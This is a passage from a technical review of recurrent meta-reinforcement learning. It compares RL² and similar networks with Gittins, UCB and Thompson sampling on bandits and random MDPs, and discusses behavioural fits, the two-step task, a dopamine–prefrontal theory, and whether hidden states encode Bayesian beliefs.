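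A version of the index that accounts for the number of pulls left does better. In *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, Kaufmann (2016) compared this version with the exact optimum on two-armed bandits of up to 70 pulls and judged it a good approximation.

Jacko computed exact optimal policies for two-armed bandits with up to 4,440 pulls on an ordinary computer, and his survey lists a 1978 calculation for 100 pulls. Wang and colleagues' first experiment also had two arms and 100 pulls, but they compared their networks with the Gittins index, UCB and Thompson sampling rather than with the optimal policy. The networks had less regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but more than the Gittins index, so they fell short of the optimum, though the experiment didn't measure how far.

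Beating UCB is less impressive if UCB has not been tuned. In the two-armed problems Jacko examined, UCB with its usual constants had five to ten times the regret of the optimal policy, and a well-chosen constant reduced this to about twice. Duan and colleagues tuned their UCB baseline.

Wang and colleagues also selected their networks, plotting the average of the best five from 100 random combinations of learning rate and discount factor. They chose the five on 150 test machines and measured their regret on another 150, so luck in the selection did not inflate the result. The curve still covers only the top 5% of runs, so it shows that outer learning can find a good bandit algorithm, but not how often it does.

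More recent papers report similar results on small bandits. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* reports that RL² earned nearly optimal return on two-armed bandits. On three-armed bandits, the agent in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* earned more than Thompson sampling, but its reward dropped sharply when the experimenters limited how much past experience it could use.

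### Memory or training?

The gap at 50 arms and 500 pulls has at least two possible causes. The network may be unable to store and process what it needs over such a long lifetime, or outer learning may fail to find the weights that would let it do so.

Duan and colleagues separated these by training the same network design to imitate the Gittins index's choices on bandits, with no reward-based training. When this network then played new bandits itself, it earned as much as the index. A recurrent network of that size can therefore hold the necessary information and act on it. Duan and colleagues concluded that a better outer algorithm should be able to close the gap.

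However, imitation removes both the reinforcement learning algorithm and the objective it was maximising. That objective discounted later rewards, so it gave early exploration less weight than the scoring did. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from the objective rather than the algorithm.

Mishra and colleagues changed the memory instead. Their network, SNAIL, can use attention to look up individual past steps, and they trained it with the same kind of outer algorithm as Duan and colleagues. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, SNAIL earned 442.6, hardly more than RL², which fits the imitation result. At 1,000 pulls, the Gittins index earned 944.1, SNAIL 889.8 and an LSTM 847.4. SNAIL closed over 40% of the gap between the LSTM and the Gittins index, so for very long lifetimes the memory matters too.

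### Random decision processes

Duan and colleagues also generated random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, in which each action gives a noisy reward and moves the agent to a random next state. An episode lasts 10 steps, and a lifetime has 10 to 100 episodes.

The strongest hand-designed algorithms were BEB, which adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, and OPSRL, an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling that plans with MDPs sampled from its posterior.

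| Episodes | RL² | BEB | OPSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156.2 | 150.2 | 144.1 |
| 25 | 445.7 | 427.8 | 425.2 |
| 50 | 936.1 | 917.8 | 930.7 |
| 75 | 1428.8 | 1422.6 | 1449.2 |
| 100 | 1913.7 | 1935.1 | 1973.9 |

RL² earns more reward than the hand-designed algorithms when lifetimes are short, but less when they are long. Duan and colleagues attribute its advantage in short lifetimes to exploiting sooner. Ten episodes provide only 100 steps, too few to estimate all the rewards and transition probabilities, so an algorithm that tries to learn the whole MDP wastes effort. RL² trained on lifetimes of this length and could adapt to them, whereas the designers of the published algorithms mostly aimed for long-run guarantees.

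To put these scores on a common scale, Mishra and colleagues divide them by the reward of an agent that knows the MDP. RL² rises from 75% of that reward at 10 episodes to 92% at 100, and OPSRL rises from 69% to 95%.

The weakness in long lifetimes persists in a newer version of RL². Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, rebuilt RL² with a transformer and a newer outer algorithm. On the same kind of random MDPs, the rebuilt agent's share of the achievable reward fell as lifetimes grew beyond 500 steps. When they also gave the network running estimates of each action's value from an ordinary reinforcement learning routine, performance kept improving with longer lifetimes. The network evidently had trouble extracting such estimates from a long history by itself.

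### Finding a target twice

Duan and colleagues tested memory across episodes with a maze task in which the target stays in the same place for two episodes. The agent sees only first-person images of a small maze. They trained it on 1,000 configurations and tested it on 1,000 others.

In successful episodes, the agent took 52.4 steps on average to reach the target the first time and 39.1 the second time. Its weights didn't change between the two attempts, so the improvement had to come through the hidden state. In mazes larger than any in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8 steps.

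The agent's memory was unreliable, and it sometimes searched in the second episode as if it had never found the target. When given more episodes than in training, it stopped improving, and its average rose to 43.9 steps by the fifth. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights. A different memory did help on this task, as SNAIL cut the second search to 34.8 steps in small mazes and 105.9 in large ones.

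### Arms that share information

Wang and colleagues used four versions of their bandit with linked arms, in which the two payout probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 in the "easy" version, 0.25 and 0.75 in "medium", and 0.4 and 0.6 in "hard". In "uniform", one probability can be anything from 0 to 1. They trained separate networks on each version and on a bandit with independent arms, then tested every network on all five bandits.

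Networks trained on any version with linked arms did better than those trained on independent arms whenever the test machines had linked arms, and worse when the test arms were independent. Training on easy or medium machines also carried over well to the uniform and hard ones, but training on hard machines carried over poorly.

The optimal policy is the same for all four linked versions, although Wang and colleagues suggest that hard training may produce an algorithm more constrained by prior knowledge. Since a success on one arm is the same evidence as a failure on the other, the agent learns the same amount from either arm and should pull the one with more evidence in its favor. Jacko credits Bradt, Johnson and Karlin with proving in 1956 that this short-sighted rule is optimal.

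An agent that had fully learned the hard machines should therefore play the easy ones well too, except perhaps after lopsided runs of results that hard machines almost never produce. The agent's poor play on easy machines suggests that its training was incomplete. This is plausible because hard machines give outer learning a weaker signal: a wrong pull lowers expected reward by only 0.2, compared with 0.8 on an easy machine.

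The task therefore also tests inference rather than exploration. On medium machines, the optimal rule pulls the worse arm only about twice in 100 pulls, counting the opening guess. Wang and colleagues describe their networks as comparable to the Gittins index on this task. However, *The Gittins Index* (2025) limits the index's guarantee to independent arms, and the arms here are dependent, so the index is no longer the standard to reach.

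When the reward input was removed as a control, performance fell to chance. The better arm is equally likely to be on either side, and the remaining inputs, the last action and the time step, should carry no information about which side it is on. Chance performance confirms that nothing else revealed the better arm, but it does not show what the network computes from the rewards when it has them.

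### Paying for information

The eleven-arm bandit requires exploration, because the agent must first pull a low-reward arm to learn which arm gives a reward of 5. Wang and colleagues' network learned to do this, while Thompson sampling searched among the other arms. UCB did worse still, because it tries every arm once before it starts choosing, and the lifetime ends after five pulls.

The network's score is stronger evidence of memory here than on most tasks, because an agent without memory could earn at most 7 on average over five pulls, while the optimal strategy earns 20.55. The network must therefore have stored which arm was good and used that information. The strategy it had to learn was still quite simple, since the first pull is the same on every machine and can be stored in the weights. Only the later pulls depend on what the agent has observed.

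The experimenters also made the signal easy to read by giving each possible reward its own input unit. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* reports that in a later variant without this aid, RL² still pulled the informative arm but did not consistently use the information it revealed.

Wang and colleagues ran two more experiments, one with drifting payout probabilities and one with two-step choices, in which the pattern of choices matters more than the total reward.

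### Learning which picture pays

The last new experiment adapted Harlow's 1949 study of monkeys. Harlow offered a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food, and changed the objects' positions between choices. After practice with many pairs, the monkeys needed only one choice with a new pair to learn which object to pick.

In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent turns its view across a simulated screen and has to look first at a central cross, then at one of two photographs. Looking at one photograph gives a reward of 1, and looking at the other gives −1. The photographs swap sides at random over up to ten choices. The test photographs never appeared in training.

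Successful networks guessed on the first choice and picked the rewarded photograph every time after that, whether or not the guess was right. The weights cannot contain the answer for a photograph the network has never seen, so the network must have linked the new image to its outcome in the hidden state. The task does not test exploration, because either first choice reveals which photograph is rewarded.

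Success depended heavily on the starting weights. With the best settings, a network with two stacked LSTMs reached top performance on 43 of 100 random seeds, and a network with one LSTM did so on 26 of 100. The published training curves average only the best 40 seeds, so they leave out most of the failed runs.

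## What choices and brain recordings reveal about the inner algorithm

An agent's sequence of choices reveals more about its learning rule than its total reward does, because different rules can earn about the same reward. Two agents with equal totals may differ in how quickly they abandon an arm after a failure, or in whether they ever return to an arm they have neglected. Psychologists have long inferred the learning rules of people and animals from such patterns, and researchers have used their methods to study recurrent agents.

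### Fitting learning rules to choices

The method starts from a candidate rule with a few adjustable numbers. A common choice is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which keeps an estimated value $V$ for each action and moves it part of the way towards each new reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The difference $r - V$ is the prediction error and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A reward of 1 raises a value of 0.5 to 0.75 when $\alpha = 0.5$, but only to 0.55 when $\alpha = 0.1$. A softmax function then turns the values into choice probabilities, $P(a) \propto e^{\beta V_a}$, where a larger $\beta$ makes the agent pick the higher-valued action more consistently.

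The experimenter runs the agent's history of actions and rewards through the rule and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the agent's choices most probable. Repeating this for several rules shows which one predicts the choices best. The comparison has to penalise extra parameters or use fresh data, because a more flexible rule always fits old data at least as well. A careful experimenter also tests the whole procedure on choices from a program whose rule is known. Even then, the winning rule is only the best of those tested, and a trained network may follow one that nobody thought to include.

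Wang and colleagues applied this method to a "restless" bandit. The payout probabilities of its two arms add up to 1 but change during the lifetime, quickly in some lifetimes and slowly in others. The rewards are the network's only evidence of which kind of lifetime it is in. When payouts change often, old results soon become irrelevant, so a good player should use a higher learning rate.

The trained network had less regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla-Wagner learner with the best fixed learning rate, which was 0.5. Thompson sampling was at a disadvantage because the experimenters' version assumed the same rate of change in every lifetime. The experimenters then fitted Rescorla-Wagner rules to the network's choices in blocks of ten lifetimes, each block either all volatile or all stable. Rules with a separate learning rate for each block predicted the choices better than rules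 with a fixed one, and the fitted rates were higher in volatile blocks. As a control, the experimenters ran the same analysis on the fixed-rate learner and correctly found no benefit from letting the rate vary.

The network's weights were frozen, so the faster learning in volatile lifetimes had to come from its hidden state. But the network need not be estimating volatility, because a Bayesian learner that assumes one fixed rate of change could produce the same result. Suppose this learner considers only payout probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the left arm. If it is undecided and the left arm fails, its belief that the left arm is the good one falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which is 60% of the way to zero. If it was already 95% sure, the same failure lowers its belief to 0.83, only 13% of the way. The learner is usually confident in stable lifetimes and takes small steps, while in volatile ones it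 is often undecided and takes large steps. A Rescorla-Wagner fit would probably give different learning rates for the two kinds of lifetime, even though the learner's rule is the same in both. The control does not exclude this, because a learner with a fixed learning rate takes the same fractional step whatever its current estimate.

The fit improved again when the experimenters added a lapse rate, which allows for choices unrelated to the estimated values. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network's algorithm is not exactly Rescorla-Wagner.

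### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner records how well each action has turned out. A model-based learner also has a model of where its actions lead, which it uses to look ahead. Wang and colleagues asked which kind of behavior would emerge in a network whose outer learning algorithm was model-free.

In each trial, the agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to state A with probability 0.75 and to state B with probability 0.25, and action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The better state is drawn at random for each lifetime of ten trials, while the transition probabilities never change. If A is better, action 1 earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 per trial on average, and action 2 earns 0.30.

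The standard analysis measures the stay probability, which is how often the agent repeats its first choice on the next trial. It sorts trials by whether the transition was common or rare and whether a reward followed. The two kinds of learner tend to do the following:

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | stay | stay |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
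| Rare transition, reward | stay | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | stay |

Rare transitions distinguish model-free from model-based learners. If action 2 happens to lead to A and the visit is rewarded, a model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat action 2, whereas a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose action 1, because it leads to A more often. The network's choices matched the model-based pattern.

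"Model-free" describes the outer algorithm, actor-critic, which builds no model of the task. But the network it trains receives the state it reached and the reward as inputs, so outer learning can strengthen any useful link between these inputs and the next choice. If action 2 leads to A on the first trial and A gives a reward, the probability that A is the better state rises from 0.5 to 0.9. On the next trial, action 1 will yield an average reward of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66, and action 2 will yield 0.34. Over many training lifetimes, switching at this point brings almost twice as much reward on the next trial as staying, and a model-free algorithm can learn to switch from that difference alone. Since the transition probabilities are the same in every lifetime, the weights can store their consequences.

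Any agent close to Bayes-optimal must show this pattern, because once it knows which state it reached, the action that took it there gives no further information about which state yields reward. A much cruder rule also produces the pattern. It chooses action 1 after a reward in A or a failure in B, and action 2 otherwise, using only the last outcome and no planning. Wang and colleagues themselves warned that the behavior has other interpretations, citing work by Akam and colleagues.

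Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, ran a longer version with 100 trials per lifetime, in which the rewards of the two states could swap on any trial. They also examined the network's prediction errors, the differences between the reward it expected and the reward it got. The errors of a model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's errors. The part of a model-free algorithm's errors unrelated to the model-based errors accounted for almost none.

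### A Bayesian reading of the same behavior

To study this kind of agent more closely, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained one with 48 LSTM units in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. Their task had transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that swapped with a probability of 2.5% per trial. The agent earned 0.64 per trial, compared with 0.5 for random choice and 0.68 for a player who always knows the better state.

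The researchers expressed the agent's preference as a log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of action 1's probability to action 2's, instead of sorting trials into four types. They plotted how much each outcome changed this preference, given its previous value. Then they made the same plots for several candidate rules fitted to the agent's choices.

The Bayesian candidate keeps a single number, the probability $b$ that A is currently the better state. Bayes' rule updates $b$ after each outcome, and a second step allows for the chance $p$ that the states have just changed places:

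$$b \leftarrow (1-p)\,b + p\,(1-b)$$

The model-based candidates instead learn a value for each state with the Rescorla-Wagner rule. They weight these values by the known transition probabilities to get a value for each action. Both kinds of candidate respond to the state that gave the reward, so both show the model-based pattern in the stay-probability test.

A single surprising reward is enough to tell them apart. Suppose the agent has come to favor B and chooses action 2, but a rare transition takes it to A, where it is rewarded. The table compares this case with one where an undecided agent gets the same reward, using Ji-An and colleagues' probabilities and an illustrative learning rate of 0.5.

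| What the learner updates | Undecided beforehand | Favoring B beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian: probability that A is better | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.05 → 0.19 |
| Model-based: learned value of A | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.60 |

Both learners move towards A, but their earlier preference affects the size of the step differently. The Bayesian learner moves by 0.29 if it was undecided and by only 0.14 if it was nearly sure of B, because one reward is weak evidence against a long record. The model-based learner moves by 0.25 if it was undecided and by 0.40 if it favored B, because its step is proportional to its prediction error. The stay-probability test detects the shared direction but not the difference in size, because it averages over the agent's earlier preference.

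In these plots, the trained agent resembled the Bayesian learner and differed from the model-based ones. This is better evidence than the stay probabilities because the candidate algorithms make different predictions here. The result conflicts less with the 2018 finding than the algorithms' names imply, because the algorithm that Wang and colleagues called model-based also tracked the probability that a given state was the better one and updated it using the true structure of the task. Its close match with the network's prediction errors therefore supports the Bayesian account as well. The new analysis counts against the narrower claim that the network learns state values from prediction errors and plans with them.

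The agent wasn't exactly Bayesian either. Ji-An and colleagues found that the same outcome could change the same preference by different amounts, depending on earlier inputs, whereas their Bayesian learner always makes the same change. Before training had converged, the agent resembled none of the known models. So the Bayesian description fits only the end of training, and only approximately. Choices also show only the part of the hidden state that affects the next action, so other researchers compare the hidden state itself with the exact belief.

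### The order in which a network learns a new task

We can also identify a learning algorithm by what it learns first. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) compares ordinary networks, which learn one problem by changing their weights, with LSTMs whose weights were frozen after training on many problems. Two of its three experiments use prediction rather than reward.

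In the first experiment, the network had to find an unknown matrix $W$ from examples of $y = Wx$ with a little noise added. Any matrix can be split into components, called singular modes, each with its own strength. An ordinary deep network learns the strong components first, and takes about nine times as long to learn a component that is 50 times weaker. The frozen LSTM needed roughly a thousandth as many examples to learn a new matrix, and took only 1.05 times as long to learn a component that was 50 times weaker.

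Bayesian inference shows the same pattern, and the formula explains why. If the examples form the rows of $X$ and $Y$, so that $Y \approx XW$, the Bayesian estimate is

$$\hat W = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y \;\approx\; \left[(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top X\right] W$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The bracket depends on the inputs seen so far but not on $W$. On average, it recovers the same share of every component, strong or weak. Gradient descent in a deep network learns each component at a speed that grows with its strength.

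The second experiment used curves made of five sine waves with random phases. An ordinary network took 6.4 times as long to learn the highest frequency as the lowest, while the frozen LSTM took 1.5 times as long. An LSTM trained on one problem also learned in stages, so the architecture doesn't explain the difference. In the third experiment, on bandits in which the right action depends on a visible context, Rabinowitz again found that meta-trained networks picked up almost all the structure at once.

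Outer learning by gradient descent had therefore not produced a faster copy of gradient descent inside the network. It is less certain whether it had produced Bayesian inference. Ordinary least squares, which uses no prior, would also learn all components of a matrix together, so the pattern fits other efficient methods too. How the networks failed is better evidence of a learned prior. They underestimated components much stronger than those in training, and an LSTM trained only on the three higher frequencies did not fit the others at all.

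### Recurrent agents and people on the same bandits

An agent can be close to optimal on a small task and still explore quite differently from a person. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) compares how networks and people play the same restless bandits, which have four arms whose rewards drift over 300 trials. The human data came from 31 men in an earlier study.

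Researchers first compared 24 network designs, every combination of two kinds of recurrent unit (plain or LSTM), two outer algorithms, noise in the hidden state or none, and three settings for a training bonus that encourages random choice. The best design was an LSTM trained by actor-critic, without the bonus but with noise that grew with the change in the hidden state from one trial to the next. Thirty trained copies of this design had about the same regret as the 31 people. The Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data favor one hypothesis over another, was 4.3, moderate evidence for no difference.

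The choices behind these equal scores were different. To describe them, Tuzsus and colleagues fitted 21 models. In the most informative one, a Kalman filter keeps an estimated mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each arm, and the learning rate for an arm is

$$\kappa_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

where $\sigma_o^2 = 16$ is the noise in a single reward. If the variance of an arm is 4, one reward moves its estimate by 20% of the prediction error. The variance of an arm that the player ignores climbs towards 123, and the next reward from it then moves the estimate by 88%. The probability of choosing arm $i$ is

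$$P(i) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,[\,\mu_i + \varphi\,\sigma_i + \rho\,H_i\,]\big)$$

$H_i$ measures how often the player has recently chosen arm $i$, so $\rho$ captures perseveration, the tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward. A positive $\varphi$ means uncertainty makes an arm more attractive. Psychologists call this directed exploration, as opposed to random exploration, which comes from noise in the choice.

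| Median | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on which the player changed arms | 31.5% | 14.5% |
| Effect of uncertainty, $\varphi$ | 1.32 | −0.23 |
| Perseveration, $\rho$ | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| Choices the model predicted correctly | 67% | 79% |

People sought out uncertain arms, whereas the networks slightly avoided them. The networks switched arms mostly after a low reward. The experimenters could predict the new arm from the hidden activity 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so the switches weren't purely random. Tuzsus and colleagues describe the strategy as a mixture of "win-stay, lose-shift" and strong perseveration.

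The networks' negative $\varphi$ is the least certain of these results, because a model without the uncertainty term fitted their choices about equally well. Uncertainty and reward are also hard to separate on a drifting bandit, because a player who keeps choosing the best arm keeps learning about it and grows uncertain about the rest. The difference between the networks and people is much clearer than the sign of $\varphi$ in the networks.

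Recurrent networks can still explore deliberately. The network in the eleven-arm bandit gave up reward on its first pull purely for information, but that information raised the expected reward of the next pull from 1.4, for a blind guess, to 5. On the drifting bandit, people and networks had equal regret, which suggests that directed exploration gains people little. Tuzsus and colleagues infer that people value information for its own sake. They did not compute the optimal policy, so the networks may have missed exploration that would have increased their reward.

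### The theory that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex

In their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain uses recurrent meta-reinforcement learning. In the standard theory, brief bursts and dips in dopamine signal prediction errors, which change synapses in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, so that rewarded actions become more likely. Two findings fit this theory poorly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, track recent actions, rewards and values as if they ran their own learning algorithm, and dopamine signals reflect knowledge of a task's structure that simple associations between actions and rewards would not provide.

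The theory makes three assumptions. First, the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions connected to it form a recurrent network that receives information about actions and rewards. Second, dopamine drives a model-free algorithm that adjusts the network's synapses. Third, animals face many related tasks. RL² has the same setup, with weights in place of synapses and a hidden state in place of neural activity. If the assumptions hold, slow, dopamine-driven learning should create a second, faster learning algorithm in prefrontal activity.

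Wang and colleagues tested the idea in six simulations, each modelled on a published experiment, with the network's weights frozen during testing. In one, an action became more likely to be rewarded the longer it went unchosen. Monkeys divide their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each option yields, and their prefrontal neurons encode the last action, the last reward and the current value of the options. The network did the same, and its units encoded the same quantities.

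Wang and colleagues returned to volatility in another simulation. Behrens and colleagues had found that people learn faster when payouts change often, and that activity in the dorsal cingulate cortex follows estimates of volatility. The network's fitted learning rate also rose in volatile periods, and the activity of about 37% of its units differed reliably between volatile and stable periods. This evidence goes further than the 2016 fits, which used only choices. Wang and colleagues stress that the inner learning rates were orders of magnitude above the outer rate of 0.00005. That comparison means little, because the outer rate scales changes to weights, while an inner rate is the fraction of a prediction error added to a value.

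The dopamine simulation is more surprising. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues had trained monkeys on two targets, only one of which gave juice, and sometimes reversed them. After a monkey discovered the reversal at one target, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the other target the next time it appeared, before the monkey had experienced any change there. A learner that updates each target separately could not do this. The simulated network could, because its prediction error is

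$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

and the value estimates $V$ come from the recurrent network, whose activity already registers which target currently pays. The fit was imperfect. In the monkeys the response to the inferred change was weaker than the response to an experienced one, and the model showed no such gap.

The simulation that departs furthest from the standard theory models a rat experiment by Stopper and colleagues. Rats chose between a lever with a small certain reward and one with a large uncertain reward. Blocking dopamine when a lever delivered its reward made the rats choose that lever less, and triggering dopamine when the risky lever failed made them choose it more. The usual explanation is that false prediction errors alter synapses. Wang and colleagues gave their network the prediction error as an input in place of the reward, and then falsified that input. The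 network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats' without any change to its weights. In this account, dopamine both trains the network and provides it with information about what has just happened.

The remaining two simulations used the two-step task and Harlow's task with unfamiliar objects. On Harlow's task, the networks' learning curves resembled those of Harlow's monkeys, but the published curves average only the 14 of 50 networks that reached top performance. Those 14 networks needed around 100,000 lifetimes on each of 32 parallel copies of the task, while the monkeys mastered it after about 300 pairs of objects. Part of this gap exists because the networks also had to learn to see and to aim their gaze, which the monkeys could already do.

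### What a match with the brain can establish

The simulations show that one mechanism can produce many effects that researchers had explained separately. Wang and colleagues did not tune the network to fit the animal data, which makes the agreement more impressive. But they looked only for qualitative effects, and some of these would appear in almost any successful learner. An agent that chooses well on a changing bandit has to remember something about its recent actions and rewards and turn it into a preference. Finding these quantities in both prefrontal neurons and LSTM units is therefore expected if both systems solve the task, and is only weak evidence that they use the same algorithm or acquired it through the same kind of training.

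Closer comparisons have found differences between the networks and both animals and people. On the two-step task, rats and networks both show the model-based pattern of stay probabilities. But Ji-An and colleagues plotted how preferences change and found that the network did not resemble animals performing the same task. In rats, a reward after a rare transition moved preferences towards indifference between the two actions, an effect absent from every standard model they tested, including the Bayesian one. In the brain-imaging study behind the original two-step task, people showed a mixture of model-based and model-free behavior, while the network of Wang and colleagues was purely model-based. Exploration also differs on the four-armed bandits.

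Tuzsus and colleagues list three general objections to networks of this kind as models of brain tissue: backpropagation, the procedure that computes the weight changes, is biologically implausible; the networks lack separate modules corresponding to brain regions; and they lack neuromodulation, the chemical adjustment of how neurons respond. Wang and colleagues' version with dopamine as an input partly addresses the lack of neuromodulation. They acknowledge the lack of separate modules, as most of their simulations treat the prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. Recordings point to a division of labor, with volatility signals in the cingulate cortex and value signals in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, may encode hidden facts about the task, such as which option currently pays.

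Experiments that interfere with the brain could test the theory more severely than correlations can. Wang and colleagues predict that inactivating the prefrontal cortex, or the parts of the striatum connected to it, should remove the knowledge of task structure from dopamine signals. Takahashi and colleagues had already reported in 2011 that expectation-related changes in dopamine firing depend on the orbitofrontal cortex. That result fits the theory, but it fits equally well with older proposals in which a cortical region supplies dopamine neurons with information about the task's hidden state, regardless of how the region acquired it. Wang and colleagues also predict that disrupting dopamine signals while an animal first learns the two-step task should interfere with the emergence of model-based behavior. This second prediction provides the more telling test because it targets the claim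 that dopamine builds the prefrontal algorithm.

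## Comparing the hidden state with the exact Bayesian belief

On a small enough task, a researcher can compute the exact belief at every step and compare it with the hidden state of a trained network. The simplest way is to train a separate map, the decoder, to predict the belief from the hidden state that the network reaches after the same history. If the decoder works on new histories, the hidden state contains the information that makes up the belief. Even then, the network may not use that information, or may store it wastefully alongside the rest of the history.

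### Decoding beliefs from networks that predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained networks on a task with no actions, modelled on a mouse experiment. A mouse smells an odor and gets a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In the harder of two versions, no liquid arrives on 10% of trials. The longer an ideal observer waits for the liquid, the more it suspects that none will come. Its belief is a distribution over 25 hidden states, 14 for the time since the odor and 11 for the wait before the next odor.

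The networks were GRUs with 50 units that received only the odors and rewards. They learned to output one number, the discounted sum of future rewards, without being given the 25 states. In the harder version, a linear decoder accounted for 67% of the variance of the belief on new trials after training, compared with 41% before. In the version where every odor brings a reward, the figure rose from 38% to 61%. Hennig and colleagues point out that the training target does not guarantee this result, because the target is a single number and the belief consists of 25.

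GRUs with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately, but the decoder recovered much less of the belief from them. Predicting reward doesn't require the whole belief, so these small networks kept only part of it instead of compressing their history into the full belief.

Another of their tasks is closer to recurrent meta-reinforcement learning. Rewards came in blocks of five trials, either all small or all large, and the network had to infer the block type from the rewards. Between trials, a trained network's hidden state settled in one place during small-reward blocks and in another during large-reward blocks.

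### Measuring the information in bits

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied agents that learned to estimate the return of each action from the history, using five kinds of recurrent cell. The researchers estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief instead of using a linear decoder. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the belief, and it includes information that a linear decoder cannot read.

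In one task, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down, then walks along a corridor and must turn toward the treasure at the end. With a corridor length of 50, there are 102 possible states (two layouts times 51 positions), so the hidden state can hold at most $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits of information about the belief. The best agents' hidden states held about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return.

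However, position accounts for $\log_2 51 \approx 5.67$ of those bits and the direction of the treasure for only 1. An agent could therefore score 5.67 bits even if it had forgotten the direction, which was the only thing it was told at the start.

The hidden state's information about the belief rose during training, but part of that rise could be due to changes in the agent's behavior. Lambrechts and colleagues measured the information on histories that the agent's current policy produced. An untrained agent that wanders near the start visits few states, so its hidden state has less to be informative about. They checked this by repeating the measurement on histories from partly and fully random policies. The information still rose with training, although it was lower the more random the actions were. Fully random behavior is the same before and after training, so the agents' memory must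 have changed as well.

In a more revealing experiment, they added irrelevant variables that drift at random and never affect the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the hidden state came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, and this continued long after the agent had reached the optimal policy. The filtering was incomplete, and with four irrelevant variables in the maze, a GRU still held more bits about them than about the maze. Even so, the direction of change fits the theory that training keeps what affects the return. It counts against the idea that training reconstructs the whole posterior, which would include the irrelevant variables.

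In the task most like meta-reinforcement learning, an agent walks on a mountainside without knowing which of four directions it faces. The direction stays fixed, like the identity of a task, and the agent must infer it from noisy altitude readings. Positions are continuous, so the researchers approximated the belief with a set of sampled states. Agents earned much higher returns as the information in their hidden states rose from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. But information and return both grow with training, so the added information may not have caused the higher returns.

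### What an untrained network already contains

The 41% that Hennig and colleagues decoded before training is a problem for all evidence of this kind, because those networks had random weights and had learned nothing about odors or rewards.

An untrained toy network shows how this can happen. Its single unit starts at zero. At each coin toss, the unit halves its value, then adds 1 for heads or subtracts 1 for tails. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the coin's bias needs to remember only the number of heads and tails.

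| Tosses | Bayesian memory | Probability of heads next | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads-tails-heads | 2 heads, 1 tail | 3/5 | 0.75 |
| tails-heads-heads | 2 heads, 1 tail | 3/5 | 1.25 |
| heads-heads-tails | 2 heads, 1 tail | 3/5 | −0.25 |

Every sequence of tosses leaves the unit at a different value, so the value records every toss. A flexible decoder can learn that 0.75, 1.25 and −0.25 all mean "2 heads, 1 tail" and then recover the belief perfectly. The unit only stores the tosses, and the decoder computes the belief from them. In a real network, noise and rounding eventually erase the oldest tosses, but hundreds of random units can preserve a fairly long history.

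Engineers use this effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a random recurrent network untrained and fit only a linear output to it. Hennig and colleagues did the same with 50-unit networks whose starting weights they had carefully scaled. These networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear decoder could read beliefs from them.

A hidden state can have high mutual information with the belief even if the network has not computed the belief. The belief is a function of the history, so a hidden state that preserves the whole history has the highest possible mutual information with it. The drop in information about irrelevant variables is harder to dismiss, because it means that training removed some information about the history from the hidden state.

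Hennig and colleagues found one measure that reliably separated trained from untrained networks: the time the hidden state takes to return to rest after an input. In the harder version of the mouse task, the exact belief returns to its resting value about 15 steps after an odor if no reward comes, and sooner after a reward. All the trained networks likewise took longer to settle after an odor than after a reward. The best of the untrained networks took around 200 steps after either.

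### State-machine simulation

Mikulik and colleagues used a stricter test than decoding, taken from theoretical computer science. A trained network with frozen weights is a state machine. Given an input $x$ and its current state $s$, it produces an output $f(x, s)$ and moves to a new state $g(x, s)$. The Bayes-optimal agent is also a state machine, whose states are sufficient statistics such as the counts of heads and tails.

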